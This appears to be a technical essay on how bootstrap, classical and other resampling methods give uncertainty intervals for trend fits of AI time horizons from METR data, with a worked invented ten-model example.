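# Bootstrap, Bayesian and model-averaged intervals for AI trend fits with few data points

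## Trend fits, doubling times and what a date interval claims

Forecasters commonly use trend fits to estimate when AI models will be able to do a certain kind of work. They plot the logarithm of several models' capability scores against the models' release dates. If the points lie roughly along a straight line, the forecasters extend the line and read off the date when it reaches a chosen threshold. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, because the score is multiplied by the same factor over equal periods of time. With base-2 logarithms, an increase of one on the vertical axis is one doubling of the score.

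The points are few, often a dozen or fewer, and they never lie exactly on the line, so a careful forecaster reports a range of dates. Some methods for producing that range refit the line to resampled data, some combine the data with prior beliefs about the rate of progress, and some average over differently shaped curves. These methods can give quite different ranges from the same points, and a reader who sees only "80% interval, 2028 to 2030" cannot tell which uncertainties it includes.

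### The time horizon

The best-known score of this kind is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. To estimate it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks, ran each AI model about eight times on each task, and fitted a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve for a probability:

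P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time a model takes, since AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of ongoing measurements, uses the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon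 therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the set.

Estimating a trend in time horizons takes two separate calculations. Logistic curves turn thousands of task results into one horizon per model, and a straight line is then fitted to those horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the logistic fits don't use release dates, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding, not a consequence of how METR computes horizons. A forecaster who fits the line to the horizons alone treats each horizon as a known number, so the error bars on the trend leave out the uncertainty from the underlying task results.

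### Growth rate, doubling time and crossing date

The trend line is y = a + bx, where y is the base-2 logarithm of a model's time horizon and x is its release date in months. The slope b is the growth rate in doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/b months. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A residual is the gap between one model's measured capability and the line, here in doublings. A model with a residual of +1 has twice the time horizon that the trend gives for its release date.

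The crossing date is the date at which the trend reaches the threshold. Counted from the last release in the data,

months to crossing = log₂(threshold ÷ fitted horizon at the last release) ÷ b

The numerator is the number of doublings left to reach the threshold. Kwa and colleagues set theirs at 167 hours, the working hours in a month, partly because new employees take roughly a month to settle in and start being worth their salary.

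A forecaster can also fix the date and read the score off the trend line. Cotra (2026) describes such a forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the long-run doubling time implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By early March METR had measured about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. That figure is close to Cotra's original median, though the change in tasks makes the comparison loose.

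Each doubling of the time horizon doubles the human working time of a task, but does not necessarily add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results on 228 tasks, allowing a nonlinear relation between log human time and difficulty, and found that difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Extending a straight line through log horizons assumes that doublings beyond the present range will be as easy, on average, as doublings inside it.

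### The least-squares slope and its standard error

The usual way to choose the line is least squares, which picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. The resulting slope is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the dates and of the log horizons. Sxx, the sum of squared distances of the release dates from their mean, measures how far the models spread out in time.

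The slope would have come out a little differently if the models had scattered differently around the trend. Its standard error is the standard deviation that the estimate would show over many repetitions. To get it, one first computes the residual scatter s, the typical size of a residual. The formula sheet in SOWISO's *Formulas, Statistical Tables and R Commands* gives both quantities:

s = √(Σeᵢ² / (n − 2)), standard error of b = s / √Sxx

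where eᵢ are the residuals and n is the number of models. The division is by n − 2 because the fit has already used the data to choose two numbers, a and b, and what remains are n − 2 degrees of freedom. The interval for the slope, as in Penn State's *Confidence Interval for Slope*, is then

b ± t* × standard error

with t* from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. With hundreds of points t* for a 95% interval is about 1.96. With few points s is itself a rough estimate, and t* grows to make up for it: 2.31 for ten models, 2.57 for seven. Seven is a realistic number. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest measured capability when released, for the years 2024 and 2025, and gave that as their reason for low confidence in a trend fitted to those years alone.

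In these formulas, doubling the span of the release dates quadruples Sxx and halves the standard error, while doubling the number of models over the same span cuts the standard error by only about a quarter.

### An invented example with ten models

The following data set is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Ten models come out, one every four months, so the first and last are 36 months apart and Sxx is 1,320.

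| Ten-model example (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Models | 10, one every 4 months |
| Sxx | 1,320 |
| Fitted growth rate | 0.25 doublings a month |
| Fitted doubling time | 4 months |
| Residual scatter s | 0.8 doublings |
| Fitted horizon at the last release | 8 hours |
| Threshold | 167 hours (one working month) |
| Crossing date | 17.5 months after the last release |
| Standard error of the growth rate | 0.022 |
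| 95% interval for the growth rate | 0.199 to 0.301 |
| The same interval as a doubling time | 3.3 to 5.0 months |

The fitted line rises by nine doublings over the 36 months, from a horizon of just under one minute to 8 hours. With a residual scatter of 0.8 doublings, a typical model is above or below the line by a factor of about 1.7, which at this growth rate equals a little over three months ahead of or behind the trend. Going from 8 hours to 167 hours is a factor of about 21, or 4.38 doublings, which takes the 17.5 months at 0.25 doublings per month.

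The standard error of the slope is 0.8 ÷ √1,320 = 0.022. With 8 degrees of freedom, t* is 2.306, so the 95% interval extends 0.051 on each side of 0.25. The corresponding interval for the doubling time is lopsided, extending 0.7 months below the central estimate of 4 months and 1.0 month above it, because the doubling time is the reciprocal of the slope and changes more for a given change in slope when the slope is small. If the same ten models had come out every two months, with the same scatter, Sxx would have been 330 and the 95% interval for the doubling time would have been 2.8 to 6.7 months.

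The earliest and latest models affect the fitted growth rate most. If the last model in the example were remeasured and its horizon turned out to be twice as long, the growth rate would rise from 0.250 to 0.264, the line would also sit higher at its right-hand end, and the crossing date would move from 17.5 months to 15.3. The same correction to one of the two models nearest the middle would change the growth rate by less than 0.002. This complicates AI forecasting because the newest models also have the least certain horizons.

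### What "95%" refers to

The interval from 0.199 to 0.301 is a 95% confidence interval. To interpret it, imagine that history runs many times with the same true growth rate and release dates but fresh scatter around the line, and that we compute an interval each time. If the assumptions hold, 95% of those intervals contain the true growth rate. This does not mean that the growth rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.199 and 0.301 in the one history we have, although readers nearly always take it that way.

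A credible interval contains the date with a stated probability, given the data and a prior. The prior is a distribution that describes what the forecaster believed about the growth rate before seeing the data. Two forecasters who use the same ten AI models but different priors will get different credible intervals, and with so few models the difference may be large.

Both kinds of interval can describe a fixed quantity such as the slope. A predictive interval is a range for a future observation or event, so it includes scatter and possible changes as well as uncertainty about the fitted line. In the example, even a forecaster who knew the true line could not predict exactly where the eleventh model would fall. With normally distributed scatter of 0.8 doublings, about one model in three would miss the line by more than a factor of 1.7. The date when somebody first measures a real model above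 167 hours is a future event of this kind, while the date when the trend line reaches 167 hours is a property of the line. It is not always clear which of the two a published date range describes.

Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value. A 95% interval is meant to have 95% coverage, but its coverage can be much lower if the assumptions fail. If it contains the true value only 70% of the time, it is too narrow, even if the arithmetic is correct. A single data set cannot reveal this, because it yields only one interval and the true value is unknown. Statisticians instead simulate data from a known trend and count how often the intervals contain the true value, or apply the method to old data and check the results against what came later.

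### How AI data depart from the textbook

The coverage of the classical slope interval depends on conditions that AI models only partly meet. A statistics textbook from MacEwan University lists four: normally distributed errors, the same error standard deviation at every value of x, independent observations, and a simple random sample.

Ten residuals are too few to show much about whether the errors are normally distributed. Equal scatter is doubtful, because recent horizons are much less certain than older ones. In a later note for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote that error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction and had since grown. Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval from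 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart, and from May 2026 METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use.

The models are not a random sample either. METR has limited capacity, measures only some releases, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In the spring of 2026, the missing models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

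The independence assumption also fails, but one form of dependence does little harm to the slope. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI models, so a set that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together. If all the points move up by the same amount, the line moves up but its slope doesn't change. They are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this. It allowed for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder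 tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time.

A robust doubling time does not guarantee a robust crossing date. If all ten horizons in the invented example are too high by that factor of 2.3, the growth rate is still 0.25 doublings a month, but the trend has another 1.2 doublings to go and reaches 167 hours 4.8 months later. If they are too low by the same factor, it gets there 4.8 months sooner. Neither error changes the slope interval.

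Other forms of dependence do affect the slope. When a developer builds three models in a row on the same foundations, all three may fall above the trend for the same reason, and a formula that treats them as independent will give too small a standard error.

### Five sources of error

A range of dates from a trend fit can be wrong for at least five reasons.

1. The tasks are one selection from the many that the testers might have used, and another selection would have given other horizons.
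2. The models are the ones that developers happened to build and release and that somebody then measured, and a slightly different set would have given a different line.
3. Models share developers, training methods and test tasks, so ten of them hold less information than ten independent points would.
4. The true trend may have another curve shape, bending upward or leveling off, that fits the existing points about as well and reaches the threshold at a very different date.
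5. The growth rate may change after the data end, for instance because developers find better training methods, run short of computing power or hand more of their research to AI.

Each method of making an interval captures only some of these sources. The classical slope interval reflects the scatter of the models around the line, which includes the second source and the part of the first that varies between models. It assumes that the models are independent and the trend is a straight line. Resampling the tasks addresses the first source and resampling the models addresses the second, but neither allows for a wrong curve shape. Averaging over curve shapes addresses the fourth, but only for the shapes the forecaster includes. A Bayesian regression can in principle include any of the five, but the forecaster has to specify how, and the interval then depends partly on those assumptions.

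The fifth source is the hardest, because existing data contain no direct evidence about future changes. Even a past change can be hard to see when the series is short. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three capability measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2. It cautioned that the WeirdML V2 series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, too little to give much chance of detecting a break.

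Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for the date of a 167-hour horizon is mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the paper's discussion, but mid-2028 to mid-2031 in its introduction. To make the plot behind the forecast, they perturbed the tasks, runs, models, human times and some details of the fitting. They did not allow for future changes in the trend or the possibility that the test tasks poorly represent real work, and they write that these two omissions account for "the majority of our uncertainty". Fitting the line only to models from 2024 and 2025 moved half of the probability to 2027 or earlier, before either interval begins.

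## Resampling tasks and attempts: the hierarchical bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how much the time horizons and their trend depend on which 228 tasks the testers happened to choose. Testers cannot write a second set of tasks just to check this, so the bootstrap draws thousands of new sets at random from the existing tasks and recalculates the horizons and the trend for each set. The spread of the results is the estimate.

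The bootstrap draws tasks with replacement, so each task goes back into the pool after it is picked. A new set can therefore contain one task three times and another not at all. Without replacement, 228 draws from 228 tasks would return the same set every time.

### METR's procedure step by step

METR's tasks come in families. One family consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can make the small puzzle has a better than usual chance with the larger one. Drawing tasks one by one would treat the two puzzles as separate pieces of evidence and make the intervals too narrow. Kwa and colleagues therefore use a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples at several levels in turn:

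1. Draw task families with replacement, as many as there were originally.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw with replacement from the model's recorded attempts, usually about eight.
4. Refit every model's logistic curve to the drawn attempts, which gives each model a new horizon.
5. Refit the straight line through the log horizons and note its doubling time.
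6. Repeat all of this 10,000 times and sort the results. The 250th and the 9,750th values are the ends of the 95% interval.

The current suite has 79 families. A draw misses any particular family with probability (78/79)⁷⁹, or about 37%, so a typical draw contains about 50 different families.

In the logistic fits, each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times. METR now recomputes these weights for every bootstrap draw, but it did not always do so. Kwa and colleagues included the missing reweighting among several real issues from their own code that they used to test AI models. A maintainer fixed it in 20 minutes, an outside contractor took 113 minutes and earned a quarter of the marks, and three AI models of the time scored zero.

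Redrawing the attempts often changes nothing, because if a model passed a task every time, every redraw also contains only passes. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the model–task pairs in METR's data are unanimous, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent given the fitted curve, so eight attempts at one task give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

Drawing at every level also counts some of the noise more than once. In the terms of Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a post on the job site's engineering blog, a cluster bootstrap draws whole groups of runs and leaves them intact, while a hierarchical bootstrap goes on to redraw inside each group. The intact groups already carry their internal noise. With F families of m tasks and k attempts at each, the variance of a model's average score is

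σ_F² / F + σ_T² / (Fm) + σ_R² / (Fmk)

where the three σ's are the standard deviations between families, between tasks in a family and between attempts at a task. Drawing families alone reproduces nearly all of this sum. Redrawing the tasks adds most of the second and third terms again, and redrawing the attempts adds most of the third once more. The noise between tasks thus counts up to twice, and the noise between attempts up to three times. A horizon is not an average score, but it should behave similarly. The excess is probably modest, because families in the current suite average only about three tasks and a single-task family leaves the second draw nothing to choose from. It makes the intervals somewhat too wide, which is the safer fault.

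### The interval for the doubling time

This procedure gave a doubling time of 207 days for the trend from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. These figures come from the revised version of the March 2025 paper, which includes OpenAI's o3, added by METR that April.

The interval extends 41 days below the estimate and 33 days above it. The classical slope interval could not have that shape, because it always extends further toward slow doubling, as in the ten-model example. The ends of the bootstrap interval are percentiles of the resampled results, which here lean toward fast growth. This is probably because the newest models' horizons have long upper tails, which raise the right-hand end of the line in some draws.

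METR has since done something close to the experiment that the bootstrap simulates. In early 2026 it replaced its 170-task suite with one of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15, and revised the definition or human time of 53 more, which left 102 unchanged. METR then remeasured 14 models. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days.

The new figure is just inside the old interval. This supports the bootstrap less than it would if the two suites shared no tasks, because the interval, as METR points out, allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the suites overlap a good deal. The sets of models also differ slightly. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A bootstrap can't account for that difference, because it draws only from the old tasks.

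### Intervals for single models

Changing the suite had a larger effect on the intervals for individual models. METR's figures are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column shows the upper end of each interval divided by the lower end.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Upper ÷ lower, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110, 1,268] | 320 [170, 729] | 11.5, then 4.3 |
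| GPT-5 | 138 [68, 281] | 214 [117, 480] | 4.1, then 4.1 |
| o3 | 94 [48, 165] | 121 [74, 201] | 3.4, then 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [28, 94] | 60 [32, 106] | 3.4, then 3.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 [4.0, 16.1] | 3.6 [1.6, 7.5] | 4.0, then 4.7 |

Most of the narrowing was in the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the table, because METR had more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. The other intervals hardly narrowed, apart from o3's.

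METR reports that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. An exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is below the old lower limit of 4.0. Part of the reason may be the plateau that Nguyen and Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises with task length. On such a plateau, a small change in the measured success rate changes the estimated horizon a lot.

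All of these figures predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its logistic fits. The fitting code had maximized ten times the log-likelihood minus β², which penalized steep curves and made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The bootstrap did not reveal the error because every refit used the same penalty.

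### Shared and independent task error

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon because an easy draw of tasks raises all the models together. The algebra is short. Write the error in model i's log horizon as c + dᵢ, where c is common to all the models and dᵢ belongs to that model alone. The resulting error in the slope is

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(c + dᵢ) / Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)dᵢ / Sxx

The common part drops out because the distances xᵢ − x̄ sum to zero.

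Suppose that in the invented ten-model example the choice of tasks leaves each horizon uncertain by a factor of two either way, as a 95% range. A factor of two is one doubling, so the standard deviation is 1 ÷ 1.96, or 0.51 doublings. If the ten errors are independent, the standard error of the growth rate is 0.51 ÷ √1,320 = 0.014. If the choice of tasks shifts all ten horizons by the same number of doublings, the standard error is zero. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the standard error is 0.014 × √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

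Real models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. Part of this correlation arises because long tasks are harder for every model, which the logistic curves already take into account, so the correlation between the errors is probably lower.

It is also unlikely to be the same for every pair. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds and o3's was 110 minutes. GPT-2's horizon depends mostly on single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds, which come from only five families. An easy draw of two-hour tasks raises o3's horizon but barely changes GPT-2's, which makes the fitted line steeper. Suppose that the five older models in the example share one error and the five newer models share another, independent error. The older models' distances from the mean date sum to −50 months and the newer ones' to +50, so the standard error is 0.51 ×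 50√2 ÷ 1,320 = 0.027, about twice what fully independent errors give.

| Task error in the ten-model example (invented) | Standard error of growth rate | 95% interval for doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all ten models | 0 | 4.0 months exactly |
| Correlation of 0.75 between any two models | 0.007 | 3.8 to 4.2 months |
| Independent | 0.014 | 3.6 to 4.5 months |
| Shared within the older five and within the newer five | 0.027 | 3.3 to 5.1 months |

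The intervals in the table reflect only the choice of tasks. Even in the first row, where the table shows zero, the growth rate would still be uncertain because the models would scatter around the line.

A March 2026 METR note on its modeling choices provides direct evidence that some task error affects only the newest models. METR recalculated its horizons without the 15% or so of tasks that are public. Most horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks at which it did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate. Cutting only the last model's horizon by 40% would lower the growth rate in the ten-model example from 0.250 to 0.240.

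How METR makes the draws determines which row of the table its own interval resembles. If each repetition uses one list of tasks for all the models, the refitted horizons rise and fall together as much as the data warrant. If each model gets its own list, the intervals for single models are the same, but the models' errors are independent by construction. The trend interval is then too wide if the true errors are mostly shared by all the models, and too narrow if they are shared only by models of similar strength.

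METR's descriptions leave it unclear whether the trend interval comes from resampling one list of tasks for all models or a separate list for each. In the March note, METR describes the resampling as "done independently for each LLM", but in a passage about fitting the individual horizons. The original paper's appeal to correlated errors fits better with a shared list, as does METR's later description of the doubling-time interval as allowing for an entirely new set of tasks. Readers could check METR's public analysis code to see whether it applies a single draw of families and tasks to all the models before refitting the line.

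### What every draw holds fixed

Each repetition uses the same models with the same release dates. Resampling the models is a separate calculation, which is harder with so few models.

The bootstrap also keeps the form of the success curve fixed. METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve to Claude Opus 4.6 and got 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, within the bootstrap interval. In one check, METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's record, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. As METR (2026) had explained in a January note on the limits of the measure, the logistic curve has only two parameters and cannot fit its top and bottom separately. A few failures on very short tasks therefore flatten the whole curve and move the 50% point to longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible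 curve substantially changed the horizons of six models in the 2-to-15-minute range and moved some of them outside METR's published 95% intervals.

Every draw also reuses attempts from one testing setup. When METR switched evaluation software and reran the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of that is chance variation between runs, but for o3 and one other model, METR found a statistically significant difference in scores between the old and new software.

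The human task times are the last input that the bootstrap holds fixed, and they are rough. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful human attempts, or a person's estimate where it has no usable attempts. METR judges that 80% of single attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four.

In the reanalysis that found the doubling time robust, ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through to the horizons, which widened their intervals by 14%. That figure understates how noisy the human times are. If their error is independent of the error already in the intervals, the two combine as squares, so the error from the human times is about 55% as large as the existing error (√(1.14² − 1) = 0.55).

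Bias in the human times is harder to deal with than noise. METR's task lengths may be too short because they leave out people who failed, many of whom would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. This barely affects the growth rate if the increase is about the same for all models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it differs between models, because human success rates on the longer tasks are often below 50%, and therefore think they may be underestimating the pace of improvement.

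METR's March note describes a bias in the other direction. The longest recorded times in a noisy set are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the task times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. METR puts little weight on the exact number and cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Still, a correction that lowers only the newest models' horizons would flatten the trend.

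### How few tasks decide the newest horizons

A task gives the most information about a model's horizon when its outcome is uncertain. In a logistic fit, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 for a task the model passes half the time and about 0.05 for one it passes 95% of the time. Most of the 228 tasks are so easy for a strong model that they add little information about its horizon.

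The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, as shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of which came from cybersecurity contests. Resampling six failures always gives six failures, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about the success rate in that range. Yet a model with a true 30% chance on each task would fail all six about 12% of the time, even if the tasks were independent.

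The newest models have the opposite problem. They pass many of the longest tasks, and the suite has little beyond those for them to fail. The 228-task suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of these. No task is longer than 30 hours, yet the interval Cotra gives for Claude Opus 4.6 reaches 66 hours. That upper end comes from extending the logistic curve into a range where METR has no results.

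### Tasks and models form a crossed table

Families, tasks and attempts are nested, because each attempt belongs to one task and each task to one family. Models do not fit into that hierarchy. Nearly every model attempts the same tasks, so the results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each model. A simple description of the score in row i and column j is

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

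where aᵢ is the easiness of the task, bⱼ the strength of the model, and eᵢⱼ whatever is peculiar to the pair, such as Claude Opus 4.6's unusual success on the research tasks. With R rows and C columns, and with both tasks and models regarded as random draws, the variance of the overall average is

σₐ² / R + σ_b² / C + σₑ² / (RC)

Resampling individual cells treats the RC scores as independent and so divides all three variances by RC. Nguyen and Fithian's table has 228 tasks and 26 models. If scores varied only because some tasks are easier than others, resampling its cells would make the standard error too small by a factor of √26, or about five.

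Resampling whole rows, so that each task keeps every model's results, gives a variance of σₐ²/R + σₑ²/(RC). This is the right variance for estimating how the same models would have done on other tasks. Nguyen and Fithian set up the problem this way, with models fixed and tasks drawn from a distribution. The same reasoning supports using one resampled list of tasks for all the models. Giving each model its own list treats the table as a nested hierarchy, as if no two models had attempted the same task.

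A forecaster who wants the interval to allow for other models as well has to resample columns as well as rows. Drawing rows and columns separately gives approximately the right first two terms but about three times the third. A cell's count in a draw is its row's count times its column's count. Each of those counts has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, so the product has a variance of about 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Peter McCullagh proved in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (2000) that no bootstrap is exact for tables of this kind. Art Owen studied the separate drawing of rows and columns in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007). This method errs on the cautious side because it overstates the variance. With hundreds of tasks, the inflated third term is usually small. The term for the models, σ_b²/C, is harder to estimate well because a trend fit may have only ten or a dozen columns.

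## Resampling models when there are fewer than twenty

METR's bootstrap uses the same 12 frontier models in every resample, so the interval of 166 to 240 days from Kwa and colleagues doesn't account for the possibility that developers could have released somewhat different ones. A forecaster can account for this by taking the measured horizons as given and resampling the models. This also captures the part of the task error that differs from model to model.

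There are three common ways to resample models. Point resampling draws whole models, each with its own release date and horizon. Residual resampling keeps the release dates and randomly reassigns the residuals among them. The wild bootstrap keeps each residual with its own model but randomly changes its sign. All three would give nearly the same interval with hundreds of models and equal scatter, but they can differ noticeably with ten. With so few models, the usual way of calculating an interval from the results also makes it too narrow.

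### Drawing whole points

Point resampling is the simplest of the three. The forecaster draws ten models with replacement from the original ten, fits a line to them, records the slope, and repeats this thousands of times. A model drawn twice counts double in that fit.

The method treats the data as a random sample from a population of models. Formally, the bootstrap replaces the unknown population with one that gives each observed point a probability of 1/n (Horowitz, 2018, *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*). It does not require the scatter around the trend to be the same at every date, because each horizon stays paired with its model's release date. But it treats the release dates as random, as if history could have put most of the models in the same year.

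Resampling models with replacement causes trouble when there are few of them. A draw of ten misses any given model with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so a typical draw holds only about 6.5 distinct models. The first and last models, which influence the slope most, are both missing from 0.8¹⁰ of the draws, or 11%. In the invented ten-model example, Sxx, which measures the spread of the dates, is 1,320. Across resamples it averages 1,188, with a standard deviation of about 375. In the draws that miss both end models it averages only 756, which makes the standard error of the slope about a third larger than in the real data. The bootstrap therefore mixes slopes from well-spread and badly spread sets of dates, even though the forecaster knows the exact spread of the real dates.

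With fewer than ten models, some draws fail. When there are six models, about one draw in 50 contains only two distinct ones. The fitted line then passes exactly through both, so there are no residuals from which to calculate a standard error. A draw can also consist of one model repeated six times, in which case no slope can be calculated, but this happens only about once in 8,000 draws.

Fitting the line only to frontier models creates another difficulty. Suppose ten of 30 measured models set a record when they came out. If the forecaster resamples all 30 and picks out the record-setters again each time, a resample can leave out some of the original record-setters but cannot add better models, so its frontier is never above the real one. Horowitz gives the maximum of a sample as a standard case in which the bootstrap fails, however large the sample. Resampling only the ten record-setters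 avoids this problem but ignores the uncertainty about which models would have set records.

### Reassigning the residuals

Residual resampling avoids the uneven dates. The forecaster fits the line once and saves the ten fitted values and ten residuals. Each new data set has the original release dates, with a randomly drawn residual added to each fitted value:

yᵢ* = a + bxᵢ + e*

Here e* is one of the ten residuals, drawn with replacement. Every resample keeps all ten dates, so Sxx is always 1,320. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014), a statistician at Google, compares this to a designed experiment in which the x values are fixed. He notes that the textbook formula for the standard error of a slope also treats the x values as fixed, even when they were random. For a trend fit, keeping the dates fixed seems the better choice because the models' release dates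 are known.

Residual resampling assumes that the trend is a straight line and that the scatter is the same at every date, so a residual from 2020 could just as well have occurred in 2026. In the University of Virginia Library's *Bootstrapping Residuals for Linear Models with Heteroskedastic Errors Invites Trouble* (2024), Jacob Goldstein-Greenwood broke the second assumption by simulating data sets of 250 points whose scatter grew with x. When the scatter was about 11 times as large at the top of the range as at the bottom, nominal 95% intervals from residual resampling contained the true slope 92% of the time, and their coverage fell further as the scatter became more unequal. The coverage of intervals from point resampling stayed close to 95% throughout.

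Those simulations had far more points than any AI trend fit, but the problem is relevant because the newest AI models have the least certain horizons. Suppose that in the ten-model example the true scatter is 0.6 doublings for the eight older models and 1.4 for the two newest. The average squared scatter is then about the same as before. The slope's true standard error is 0.027, but assuming equal scatter at all ten dates gives 0.023. The two newest models account for 78% of the slope's variance, and residual resampling assigns their large residuals mostly to models that affect the slope less.

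### The wild bootstrap

The wild bootstrap allows for unequal scatter by keeping each residual with its own model. To make a new data set, it adds either +eᵢ or −eᵢ, with equal probability, to the fitted value of the model released at date xᵢ, where eᵢ is that model's residual. Each model stays the same distance from the original fitted line but may switch sides. The method assumes that the release dates are fixed, the trend is straight and the errors are independent, but the amount of scatter may differ between models.

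The residuals at the ends of the line need a correction first. Least squares pulls the line toward the earliest and latest models, so their residuals tend to be smaller than their true errors. The size of the pull is called leverage:

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Sxx

In the example, leverage hᵢ is 0.35 for the first and last models and 0.10 for the two in the middle. If the true scatter is σ everywhere, residual i has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − hᵢ), which is 0.81σ at the ends and 0.95σ in the middle. Without a correction, the wild bootstrap would give a standard error about 15% too small, compared with 11% for residual resampling, because it keeps the most shrunken residuals at the dates that most influence the fitted trend.

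Dividing each residual by √(1 − hᵢ) removes the bias when the scatter is equal across points. *Small-sample performance and underlying assumptions of a bootstrap-based inference method* (2017) uses this correction with random signs. A stronger correction divides by 1 − hᵢ, which enlarges the end residuals by 53%, compared with 24% for the first. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) lists both among the standard corrections for unequal scatter and cites simulations by Long and Ervin in favor of the stronger one.

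Ten models allow only 1,024 patterns of signs, and six allow only 64. With six models, the 2.5% of results beyond each end of a 95% interval amount to fewer than two patterns, so the ends are very coarse. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) discusses the same problem for groups of observations. For fewer than about 12 groups, it recommends Webb's scheme, which replaces the random sign with a random multiplier that can take six values.

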